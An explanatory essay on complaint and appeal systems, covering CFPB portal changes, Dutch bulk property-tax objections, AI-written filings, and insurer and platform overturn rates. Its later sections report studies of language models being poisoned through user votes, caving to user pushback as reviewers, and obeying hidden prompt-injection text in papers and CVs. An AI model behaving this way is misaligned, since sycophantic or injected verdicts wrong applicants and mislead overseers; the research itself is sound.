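On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added three pages of notices that people must click through before they can complain. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reports that the notices tell consumers in capital letters that they must first dispute errors with the credit bureau. Consumers must also attest that they have done so and that their information is true, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. ProPublica reports that the notices appeared a week after the credit bureaus' trade association sent the CFPB a letter. The association calls the changes necessary to stop widespread misuse.

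Consumer groups object that the 2010 law that created the CFPB contains no such condition. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) adds that the notices appear before people file any complaint, even one about a mortgage. The statute on disputes requires the CFPB to forward complaints from people who appear to have disputed an entry already, but it doesn't forbid forwarding others, so it doesn't settle the argument.

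The CFPB is considering letting credit bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed first. This rule would also rely on the bureaus' records of earlier disputes, which differ widely. In around 90 percent of complaints about inaccurate entries, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the credit bureau. Between 2024 and mid-2025, Experian confirmed this about as often as consumers reported it, but Equifax confirmed it in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent. If the bureaus sent back every complaint for which their own records showed no dispute, Equifax could return almost two thirds of these complaints and TransUnion 70 percent.

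The CFPB announced further changes on 24 June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). People who open an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, third parties must disclose their involvement, and a new manual standardises what counts as relief. The CFPB also plans to check addresses and is exploring a separate category for users who appear to abuse the process. Identity checks should stop bots and firms that file without a customer's knowledge, but they do not stop Dana, who complains in her own name about a debt she owes. They may also hinder people who need help, such as elderly parents whose children file for them. The CFPB says it is preparing guidance for such helpers.

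On 14 August the CFPB stopped publishing the texts of complaints, arguing that they are unverified, present only one side and can mislead. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* (2026) calls this a way to shield corporations from scrutiny. Jacobs (2026) writes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* that the texts often helped ProPublica's reporters spot larger problems. The decision also affects people who worry about fraud, because the comparison that exposed the 204 mass-used templates relied on the published texts.

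### Estimates from companies that sell protection

TransUnion's *What is credit washing?* gives the largest figures for the damage. It reports that suppression, meaning the hiding of entries, removed nearly $10 billion of charge-off losses (debts that lenders had written off) from credit reports in 2024. It also reports that consumers' disputes led to six times as many suppressions of written-off accounts in August 2025 as in January 2024. TransUnion has an interest in these figures because it sells lenders a product for detecting credit washing and has to defend its own handling of disputes.

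TransUnion's definition is also much wider than SentiLink's, and it includes accurate entries that lenders remove themselves. By TransUnion's count, lenders initiate 97 percent of all suppressions of written-off accounts. If the dollar amounts split the same way, consumers' disputes would account for about 300 million of the 10 billion dollars. Even this estimate is uncertain, because TransUnion's lender-initiated category includes disputes that lenders failed to answer in time, and false disputes can succeed that way.

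TransUnion reports that when people had entries suppressed after identity theft claims, lenders soon wrote off 31 percent of the accounts those people opened afterwards, compared with 6 percent for people with no suppressions. This suggests that many of the suppressed defaults were real, since identity theft victims shouldn't be riskier than anyone else. But it doesn't show how many of the claims were false. For example, if lenders wrote off 50 percent of false claimants' accounts and the normal 6 percent of genuine victims' accounts, 43 percent of the claimants would be genuine victims.

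### When corrections become training data

A false dispute affects a decision about one person, but it also affects others if the lender trains its next model on the altered files. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers have a default on file and 30 percent of them will default again, while 9,000 have clean files and 5 percent of them will default. If false disputes remove the defaults from 200 files in the first group, the clean group grows to 9,200, with 510 future defaults instead of 450. The default rate the model learns for clean files rises from 5 to 5.5 percent, so the 9,000 borrowers whose files were always clean look slightly riskier and may pay more.

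Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from. Email providers encountered it early because their filters learn from the messages users report as spam or not spam. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described how groups of spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large numbers of their own messages as not spam. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

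Suppose a filter blocks a sender when more than half of the reports about that sender are for spam. If 400 real recipients report spam and the spammer uses 1,600 new accounts to report "not spam", only 20 percent of the reports are for spam and the messages get through. If the provider counts a report from a new account as one twentieth of a normal report, the spam share rises to 400 out of 480, or 83 percent, and the filter blocks the sender again. But honest people with new accounts then also have little influence, much like honest consumers when a credit bureau distrusts form letters.

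Chatbots can be manipulated in a similar way when a company trains them on users' votes for and against their answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues had one user ask a language model to give either a normal answer or a planted one at random, then vote for the planted one. After training on these votes, the model became more likely to give the planted answer to other people who hadn't asked for it. The method could insert invented facts and insecure programming habits. The researchers ran the experiment on models they trained themselves, and a company's chatbot would be harder to influence if the company filtered or limited each user's votes.

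Credit disputes differ from these cases because a credit bureau can correct a file without retraining a model. Companies come closer to the email case if they treat successful appeals as proof that their model was wrong and train the next version on them. A group that wins many false appeals would then change the model's decisions about people who resemble its members.

Honest appeals can distort such a model too, because some people appeal more readily than others. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two towns. In the first town 40 of them appeal and win, but in the second, where fewer people have the time or know their rights, only 10 do. The bank then trains its next model on 40 corrected errors from the first town and 10 from the second, so the new model corrects more mistakes in the first town.

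## Bulk objections for payment or delay

How readily people appeal depends partly on what it costs them to file. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use a standard economic model in which people submit a request if they expect to gain more than it costs them. For objections, it helps to add what the person gains from delay. A person then files if

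*p* × *B* + *D* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what success is worth, *D* is the value of delay and *c* is the cost of filing in money, time and effort.

Suppose a homeowner has a 10 percent chance of saving 300 euros in tax by objecting and gains nothing from delay. The objection is worth 30 euros to her. She won't file if writing it takes an evening that she values at 60 euros, but she will if a website writes it for her and she loses only 5 euros' worth of time.

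Someone claiming 300 euros needs a 20 percent chance of success to justify filing at a cost of 60 euros, but less than 2 percent at a cost of 5 euros. Cheaper filing therefore brings in weak claims, but also strong claims over small amounts. Someone with a 90 percent chance of getting back 40 euros expects to gain 36, so he files only at the lower cost. If objections multiply when filing gets cheaper, the tax office can't tell from their number whether the new claims are weak or just small.

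Schmitz and colleagues caution that individuals rarely calculate like this, because stigma and dread of paperwork also keep them from filing, but the model often describes whole populations well. For example, reports rose by 33 percent when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

If an intermediary firm files for the homeowner at no charge, almost any chance of success makes an objection worthwhile for her. The firm makes its own calculation, in which *B* is the fee it earns if the objection succeeds. If the fee is 530 euros and each objection costs the firm 60 euros, the firm breaks even at a success rate of about 11 percent, however much its clients save.

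### Dutch property valuations

The Netherlands has ten years of experience with firms that work in this way. Every year, Dutch municipalities value about 9.5 million properties under a law called the WOZ. The value affects the owner's municipal property tax, water board charges and income tax. Municipalities value homes largely by model, comparing each home's recorded features with those of recently sold homes. An owner who disagrees has six weeks to object, free of charge.

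On 17 August 2018, in a challenge to one of these valuations, the Dutch Supreme Court held that an authority that relies wholly or partly on an automated process must let the person concerned inspect and check the choices, data and assumptions behind the result. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the owner faces a black box and can't argue with the authority on equal terms.

This right helps anyone who suspects an error, and bulk filers also use it. *De hoogte en de structuur van de kostenvergoeding* (Hoeben and Toolsema, 2021) examined all 45 objections that the largest firms in this business had sent to one small municipality that year. Every firm asked for the valuation report, and one asked for the past five years. Four asked for the land prices behind the valuation, and three asked for rating factors or calculation models. Such data are needed to check a computed value, but the municipality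 has to answer each request whether or not the firm reads the reply.

The objections had a fair chance because a model's data on a home is never complete. The data may include the right floor area but not the fact that the bathroom dates from 1978. Sale prices also vary by chance. Hoeben and Toolsema cite research that puts this variation at 6 to 9 percent of a home's value, so even a good model will often miss the price by that much. Until 2010 Dutch law ignored differences of up to 2 to 5 percent, depending on the value of the property. The Supreme Court struck down that margin, and since then a correction of 1,000 euros, the smallest possible, has counted as a success.

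### A fixed award for every success

Dutch law gives people who win an objection with professional help an award towards the cost of that help. Firms built a no-cure-no-pay business on these awards. A homeowner usually paid nothing even if she won, and the firm collected the award from the municipality. In 2021 a firm could earn 265 euros for filing the objection, 265 for attending a hearing and 106 for a valuation report based on a look at the outside of the house. These amounts, 636 euros in total, did not depend on how long the firm had worked or how much the value had changed.

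Hoeben and Toolsema estimated that an objection took a firm two hours at most. The eight largest firms filed more than 80,000 objections in 2020. Even if each firm had ten permanent employees, which is probably too high, every employee would have handled more than four a day. Temporary staff may have shared the work, so the estimate is rough, but the letters also suggest little effort. Some gave no reason. One firm's letters used five standard complaints, always in the same words and order, which matched the boxes that owners ticked on its website. All the firms asked for a hearing in advance. Hearings often took five minutes or less per home, and some firms sent in the text they would have read out.

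These methods worked. One group of municipalities upheld 163 of the 343 objections (48 percent) from the firm that used standard complaints, although the firm took part in the hearings only in writing.

The fixed award explains the low effort. Another hour spent on an objection slightly improves a firm's chance of success but doesn't raise its fee, so in most cases the firm earns most by doing the minimum. A higher award also makes weaker cases worth filing. The incentive is different for commercial property, where some firms also charged the client 25 percent of the tax saved and so gained from a larger reduction. Firms that faced the same incentive still behaved differently, and one ran its own valuation before filing and advised owners against objections that were unlikely to succeed.

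Some caution is due because the association of Dutch municipalities commissioned the study and the firms' trade association declined to take part. But the law sets the amounts of the awards, and the letters are evidence of the method regardless of who paid for the analysis.

### When time is worth money

So far *D* has been zero. Its value to the person who objects depends on whether the decision takes effect while the objection is pending. Under Dutch law, an objection normally does not suspend the decision. A homeowner who objects still owes the tax, though she can ask the municipality to defer payment of the disputed part.

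In Germany, an objection to a job centre's demand for repayment of basic income support generally stops collection until the dispute is over, whereas an objection to a cut in current payments does not stop the cut. Suppose the demand is for 1,200 euros, the dispute lasts 18 months and the person would otherwise have to borrow the money at 12 percent a year. The delay saves 216 euros in interest, so an objection that costs 5 euros is worth filing even with no chance of success. The suspension also protects people from having to find the money for a demand that turns out to be wrong.

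The GDPR allows a milder form of delay. A borrower who objects to a credit bureau's use of her data can have that use restricted while the bureau considers the objection. A few months without a bad entry on her report may be enough for her to get a loan.

The Dutch firms are a documented case of delay for gain, although the money came from compensation for slow cases, not from postponing a payment. Dutch courts allow a total of two years for an objection and the first court ruling, with six months for the municipality and eighteen for the court. People who wait longer can claim compensation for the stress, which the courts had set at 500 euros per half-year. The Dutch government reported in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (Tweede Kamer, 2023) that the firms requested hearings en masse, which made their objections take several months longer than others. The government wanted to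 make it less profitable to provoke procedural errors or stretch a case past the deadline.

The government was defending a bill against these firms at the time, and the firms had another reason to want hearings, since each hearing could earn an award. The delay may have been a by-product in many cases, but it still affected everyone else with a tax case. The average case took 264 days in 2020 and 487 days in 2022, which the government linked to the growing number of disputes over property values and car tax. This congestion reinforces itself, because more cases run late and qualify for compensation as the courts fill up.

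### The cut in awards

Since 1 January 2024, the law has reduced the standard award to a quarter, or to a tenth in court if the owner wins only on a procedural point, such as a late decision. Parliament also lowered the compensation for slow cases to 50 euros per half-year. Municipalities must now pay the money to the owner, so that owners see what others earn in their name. A firm can still require its clients to pass the money on.

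In the earlier example, the firm's fee drops from 530 to about 132 euros. With costs of 60 euros per objection, it must now win 45 percent of its objections to break even, up from 11 percent. Few firms could reach that rate by filing for everyone who asks.

The courts delayed the effect of the cut. Schep (2025) recounts in *Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat* that in July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside an older rule that gave objections about property values and car tax a lower base rate than other objections. This raised the amount to which the new reduction applied, so parliament halved the multiplier from 0.25 to 0.125 for 2025. In a separate case testing the 2024 law itself, the advocate general, who advises the Supreme Court, considered that parliament had adequate grounds to act against what he called parasitic business models at public expense. In January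 2025 the court accepted the reduced awards for firms that work this way.

The table combines figures from *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) and *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), annual reports by the Waarderingskamer, the national supervisor of these valuations. The column for everyone else is the total minus the firms' objections. The awards include those for commercial property.

| Year | Homes under objection | Through no-cure-no-pay firms | Everyone else | Average rise in home values | Share upheld at least in part | Awards paid |
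|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 268,000 | 121,000 | 147,000 | 9.5% | 38.4% | €20 million |
| 2023 | 685,000 | 305,000 | 380,000 | 17.0% | 33.7% | €41 million |
| 2024 | 355,000 | 188,000 | 167,000 | 2.8% | 33.8% | €32 million |
| 2025 | 286,000 | 154,000 | 132,000 | 5.4% | 30.2% | €14.5 million |
| 2026 | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 | 10.6% | due in 2027 | due in 2027 |

The early counts, taken before late objections came in, fell from 595,000 in spring 2023 to 325,000 a year later. The table suggests that most of this fall had causes other than the law, though Schep took it as a sign that the law was working. Between 2023 and 2024 the firms filed 117,000 fewer objections, but everyone else filed 213,000 fewer, and a cut in the firms' income can hardly have discouraged people who weren't using them. Home values had jumped by 17 percent in 2023 and rose by only 2.8 percent in 2024, so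 many fewer owners were shocked when they opened the letter. People without a no-cure-no-pay firm also accounted for more than half of the surge in 2023.

The effect of the law is much clearer in 2026. Values rose by 10.6 percent and the Waarderingskamer had expected more objections, but the share of homes under objection fell from 3.3 to 2.5 percent because the firms filed only 36,000 objections, down from 154,000. The firms had also almost stopped advertising. The awards took longer to fall, dropping by only €9 million in 2024, because disputes from the 2023 wave were still reaching the courts.

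In 2023 the government estimated that the total public cost of these objections, including the staff who handled them, was about three times what municipalities paid in awards.

### What a success rate says about abuse

In the same note to parliament, the government said that municipalities wholly or partly uphold about four in ten objections on homes. This matched the 38.4 percent of 2022, but by 2025 the share had fallen to 30.2 percent.

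Even a success rate of three in ten is high for a practice that officials describe as misuse. A municipality upholds an objection only if it changes or withdraws its own valuation. Hoeben and Toolsema reproduce the supervisor's reasons for 4,387 successful objections by firms. In 87 percent of them, the municipality had either recorded the quality or upkeep of the property wrongly (2,012 objections) or made some other demonstrable error in the valuation (1,811). The average correction was around 9 percent, or 36,000 euros on a 400,000-euro home, which is at the top of the range that chance variation in prices would explain.

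The figure may still overstate the merit of the objections, because it counts corrections as small as 1,000 euros. A municipality must either grant an objection in full or hold the hearing that the firm has asked for, so a busy official has a reason to concede a small claim. Hoeben and Toolsema also report that municipalities uphold firms' objections less often than those of owners who write their own, as would be expected if firms are willing to accept weak cases.

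The figure also doesn't show how many Dutch valuations are wrong, because owners with a leaking roof object more than owners without one. In 2025, objections changed the value of 0.9 percent of all homes. Some valuations of the other 99.1 percent must also have been wrong, but only a random check would show how many.

Objections also correct mistakes mainly in one direction. Suppose a model overvalues 100 homes by 10 percent and undervalues another 100 by the same amount. Thirty owners in the first group object and get a correction, while nobody in the second group objects. Municipalities decide in advance how much property tax to raise and set the rate to match, so once those 30 pay less, everyone else will tend to pay slightly more. All 30 objections were right, but the other 70 owners in the first group, who were already paying too much, now pay even more.

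"Abuse" is therefore a poor description of the objections themselves, because those that succeeded corrected errors and the others may have been honest mistakes. It better describes steps that did nothing for the owner, such as when a firm requested a hearing only for the fee or caused a delay to collect compensation. Parliament made a similar distinction when it set the lowest award for purely procedural wins.

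The cut also had a downside for owners. In 2026, municipalities received objections on 66,000 fewer homes than the year before. If they had upheld 30 percent of the missing objections, about 20,000 owners would have got a lower value. The Waarderingskamer is satisfied that owners remain well protected, because most municipalities are easy to reach, many correct errors without a formal objection, and it saw no media complaints about access to justice. But owners who don't know that their home is valued too high won't complain. In "It was a pleasant conversation, but unfortunately your objection is too late" (title translated), Schep also warns that an owner who has a friendly phone call with the municipality may let the six weeks for objecting pass.

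If the firms filed mostly weak cases, the share of successful objections should rise in 2026, now that the firms have largely withdrawn.

### Filings written with AI

The firms used web forms and standard paragraphs to make objecting almost free for homeowners. A chatbot can now do much the same for nearly any procedure, with no firm involved and no award needed to pay for it. Schmitz and colleagues call the result agentic flooding, which occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search.

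The search for cases covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to freedom of information. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. For each one that passed a first check, language models gathered evidence and criticised it, and one of the researchers made the final decision. A case needed a plausible way for AI to make filing cheaper, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

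This left 84 cases in 11 countries. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Most users acted in good faith. The exceptions include people in Brazil who applied for disability benefit with medical certificates that AI had made up, and organised campaigns in the United States that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

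Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, or how common such surges are. Only 25 of the cases come with yearly figures, and in some of those the numbers were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They argue that any other explanation would have to account for officials in many countries making the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and the search kept only cases in which someone had blamed AI. The method can also miss cases, because officials recognise AI from the style of a long letter, but a short online form looks the same whether or not AI filled it in.

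The Dutch valuation objections are one of the 84 cases, and Schmitz and colleagues place them among the more severe. Yet the number of homes under objection fell by two thirds between 2023 and 2026, while chatbots spread. The loss of income evidently affected the firms more than cheaper letters did. Any effect of AI is more likely to show among objectors who don't use the firms, whose objections rose from 132,000 to 184,000 in 2026. But valuations were also steep that year, and some of the firms' former clients must have started to write their own objections. We can't tell from the figures how much each of these causes contributed.

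Claimants in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, pay no court costs and need no lawyer, so for many of them the main obstacle to suing was writing the claim. Schmitz and colleagues report that caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55 percent in 2025, which the courts attribute largely to claims written with AI. People who lose a benefit now sue more often because it has become easy. Schmitz and colleagues add that there is no evidence that this improves claimants' chance of winning.

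The effect of a rise in claims depends on whether their chance of success has stayed the same or fallen. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 claims a year and upheld 300. If it now receives 1,550 and still upholds 30 percent, 465 people win, and 165 of them would previously have gone without money the law owed them. If it still upholds 300, the 550 extra claims have only added work. The caseload rises by the same amount in both situations, so the court would have to compare its rulings from before and after the rise to know which had happened.

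The length of the claims is a separate burden, which a limit on the number of filings would not address. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a judge would need over 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read one.

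## Appeals aimed at the reviewer

A reviewer who can't read everything submitted, such as a judge given 4,000 pages, has to choose what to read, and a claimant with a weak case can benefit from that.

Suppose a bank refuses Marta a loan because she scored 0.87 against a cut-off of 0.90. A letter won't change her score, but the employee who reviews her case can still approve the loan. That employee may have ten minutes for the file. Marta chooses what to add to it, so she might send her new employment contract without the page about the trial period, and in most reviews nobody argues the other side. But a reviewer who ignored everything applicants sent couldn't help people whose files contain errors.

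Hurried reviewers also make mistakes that hurt applicants. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer that refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because its reviewer had missed the authorisation in the file.

### Who appeals, and who wins

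The best figures on human review come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insure about 33 million mostly older Americans under the federal Medicare programme. These insurers require prior authorisation for many costly treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before the patient receives it. They increasingly use AI in this process, but the figures don't separate automated refusals from those made by staff.

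*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of them, and the insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials at least in part.

Figures for 2025 are lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the share overturned at 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 81 to 67 percent may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights insurers by membership.

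Of every 1,000 denials in 2024, insurers reconsidered 115 on appeal and overturned about 93. That doesn't mean about 80 percent of all denials were wrong, because people who appeal, like the Dutch homeowners who objected, are not a random sample. The number of wrong denials per 1,000 would be about 93 if the other 885 were all correct, and about 807 if they were wrong at the same rate as the appealed ones.

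The inspector general's office came closer to the true rate of wrongful denials by drawing a random sample of the denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2014–2016, insurers had overturned about 75 percent of appealed denials. The years differ, and the older figure includes refusals to pay for care already given, but much of the gap is probably due to which denials were appealed.

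If 13 percent of the 2024 denials were also wrong, and every overturned denial was one of them, the error rate would be 81 percent among appealed denials and 4 percent among the rest. That would still leave about 150,000 wrong denials uncorrected.

An overturned denial isn't always a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both to deny the request and to approve it later.

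Overturn rates also vary greatly between treatments. The figures below are for June 2024, except the first row, which covers all of 2024. The nursing facility figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The hospital and rehabilitation figures come from Henry's article *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, written for the American Medical Association, which campaigns for changes to prior authorisation. The last column is the product of the two before it.

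| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | about a third | 43% | about 14% |
| Long-term care hospital | about a third | 36% | about 12% |

The share of appeals won ranges from 36 to 95 percent, while the share of all denials overturned ranges from 9 to 17 percent. This would make sense if people with the strongest cases appeal first, so that additional appeals tend to be weaker. Not all insurers fit that pattern. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won only 51 percent of those appeals. Henry infers that many patients who didn't appeal would probably have received the treatment if they had. Some would have, but we can't tell how many from the success of those who did appeal.

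None of these figures is evidence that patients manipulate reviewers. The insurers are reversing their own decisions at their own expense. In Medicare Advantage they may have a particular reason to do so, because a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this makes insurers examine appeals more closely, which could explain why the overturn rate is higher there than in the other two programmes.

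### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. If that fails, they can take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

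*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports, finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46 percent at TikTok, 10 percent at YouTube and 94 percent at the online retailer SHEIN. The blogger calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but, like the insurance figures, it covers only contested decisions.

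According to the same tally, platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 disputes that independent bodies decided in that half-year. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of these bodies, suggests that many of these losses reflect missing content rather than bad moderation. Of the centre's roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 72 percent went to the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. Platforms lost 88 percent of cases overall, but 59 percent of those in which the centre saw the content.

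Even the 59 percent figure depends on who complains. About half of the cases reviewed were complaints that a platform had left hate speech online, and the centre agreed with 70 percent of them. The centre also attributes its busiest month to strong engagement from user groups, which can pick clear cases. Users with suspended accounts won only 35 percent of their reviewed cases, which numbered fewer than 150.

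Winning by default is like disputing a true entry on a credit report and having it removed because the lender didn't answer in time. But it is less useful to an abuser, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platform. The centre hears every week from frustrated users, many of whom have won by default and got nothing.

The clearest count of misuse comes from platforms, which may suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. Platforms issued about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 92 percent of them but handled only about 15 percent of the complaints with a reported outcome. It may receive unusually many bad complaints, or it may label complaints unfounded more readily than other platforms do. Because YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, its share of suspensions doesn't show which explanation is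 right. The same problem applies to the figure for the credit bureau that returned most of the complaints suspected of fraud.

Impostors misuse account recovery, the process that lets people back into an account after they lose their password or phone. In 2012, hackers posing as the technology journalist Mat Honan persuaded Apple's support staff to let them into his account, then erased his phone, tablet and laptop. Staff who handle recovery requests face the same dilemma over checks as companies that answer access requests, and it is harder because the real owner may have lost the usual proof of identity.

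### When the reviewer is a language model

A language model can read 4,000 pages in minutes, so it is an obvious choice for checking appeals or summarising them for staff. But language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy, so an appellant might win simply by disagreeing.

The experiment closest to a real appeal is *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), in which language models had to approve or deny requests by applying written criteria to verified facts. It found that a model can give more weight to an unverified claim if the claim arrives in a separate message. The researchers also tested follow-up messages saying that the customer's statement had been verified. This comparison matters because a good reviewer should change a decision when a new fact has been verified.

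*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) started from a similar hypothesis, that a counterargument would persuade a model more when it came as a user's reply than when the model compared it side by side with another answer.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest test of pushback, with about 760,000 trials on eleven leading models. Each model judged 240 short moral stories. The researchers then replayed the conversation with and without an added line in which the user disagreed, to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the line, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 25 points more often, while the line had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5.

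Averages like these don't show what happens in borderline cases. On ten stories where Sonnet 5 was undecided from the start, the same line raised the rate of changed verdicts by 92 points. An applicant who scores 0.87 against a cut-off of 0.90 is more likely to appeal than one who scores 0.40, so a reviewer that is weakest on close cases will see many of them.

The moral stories had no agreed right answer. When Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and it then usually reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing work, and when given a contrary opinion it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models changed their answers often, but only Sonnet 4.6 would be useful for reviewing appeals.

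*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4 to 11 percent of their answers. False claims from the user raised this to between 15 and 34 percent. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model gave up correct answers 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time under pressure. They corrected wrong ones only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time, in 136 trials each. The gap might be smaller for appeals, because a model that drops a wrong refusal can only approve, whereas in question answering it may switch to another wrong answer.

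Suppose a reviewer grants 40 percent of appeals regardless of merit, and 130 of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong. It overturns 52 wrong refusals and 348 correct ones. Its 40 percent overturn rate is about the same as the platforms', so no one could tell from that rate alone that the reviewer is useless.

AI agents acting as judges have a related weakness, since cues that point to a particular verdict can mislead them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested several of these judges on about 980 items each, with such a cue added. One judge's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 47.0 percent when the cue was misleading. This drop is a worst case, because it assumes an attacker who knows which verdicts the judge would otherwise get right and targets only those.

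### Hardship stories and hidden instructions

Appeals often include things that the rules don't count, such as an illness in the family. People find these hard to ignore. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) cites a review of 48 studies in which jurors were still influenced by evidence they had been told to disregard.

Chun and Elkins tested whether language models have the same problem, using loan applications, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one case, the rules required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672. The model saw either a vivid account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral text of the same length. Over 16,564 responses from eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the hardship stories changed the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The models usually changed their decision when the relevant fact changed, so they weren't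 simply rigid.

Other experiments give less reassuring results. *Framing Matters* (2026) presented the same facts in different ways for decisions such as those in legal reasoning, and models changed their decision 28.6 percent of the time on average. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording led every model tested to give higher scores to flawed answers. The results most likely differ because Chun and Elkins used cases with a clear rule and a clear answer. A credit score of 672 is below 680 however sad the applicant's story is, but wording can more easily affect a judgment about whether someone acted reasonably.

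Emotional appeals can also backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors in criminal cases, and emotional statements by the defendant could help or hurt the defense.

Some people hide instructions to the AI in documents so that human readers won't see them, which computer scientists call indirect prompt injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes academic papers with hidden text meant to obtain favourable reviews, and earlier cases of job applicants hiding instructions in their CVs. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a method for detecting such text, reports more examples in CVs, papers and theses.

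The effect depends heavily on the task. When Chun and Elkins inserted a plain instruction to approve, seven of the eight models that had resisted hardship stories obeyed it. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), however, a hidden instruction only modestly raised the scores that an AI gave to academic papers and barely changed the text of the reviews. A person who reads the whole review might notice that the criticisms don't match the score. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* reports much larger effects from other research, with scores rising from 5.34 to 7.99, but its author found no effect when explicitly asking the AI for critical comments.

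*PhantomLint* also found hidden text meant to reveal whether a reviewer had used AI, which is a more defensible purpose. Someone in Marta's position has a right to human intervention, so she has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a human read her appeal.

### Appealing until someone says yes

People with weak cases can also just keep trying. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves a weak claim with probability *q* each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

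1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 5 percent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed is about 40 percent, and with 14 attempts it is just over 50 percent. On average it takes 20 attempts to win. If each one costs 5 euros, it is worth continuing to try for anyone who stands to gain more than 100 euros.

This one-sidedness matters even if a reviewer errs equally often in both directions. Chun and Elkins compared pairs of responses based on the same facts and found that the decision differed in 2.9 percent of pairs, changing to approval about as often as to refusal. But applicants appeal only the refusals, so random errors favour those who keep appealing.

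Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that one reviewer in ten approves half of all weak claims and the other nine approve none. The average approval rate is still 5 percent. If every new appeal goes to a randomly chosen reviewer, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 40 percent, which matches the formula. If the same reviewer keeps the case, that chance is only about 10 percent, because nine claimants in ten have a reviewer who never approves weak claims.

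A reviewer who can see nine earlier refusals may also become more sceptical, which lowers the chances even of people with good claims. Language models vary in how they react to repetition. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models and found that Grok 4.2's reasoning gave in to the user 37 percent of the time after a single challenge and 11 percent under repeated pressure. For Mistral Small 4, the rates were 61 and 57 percent.

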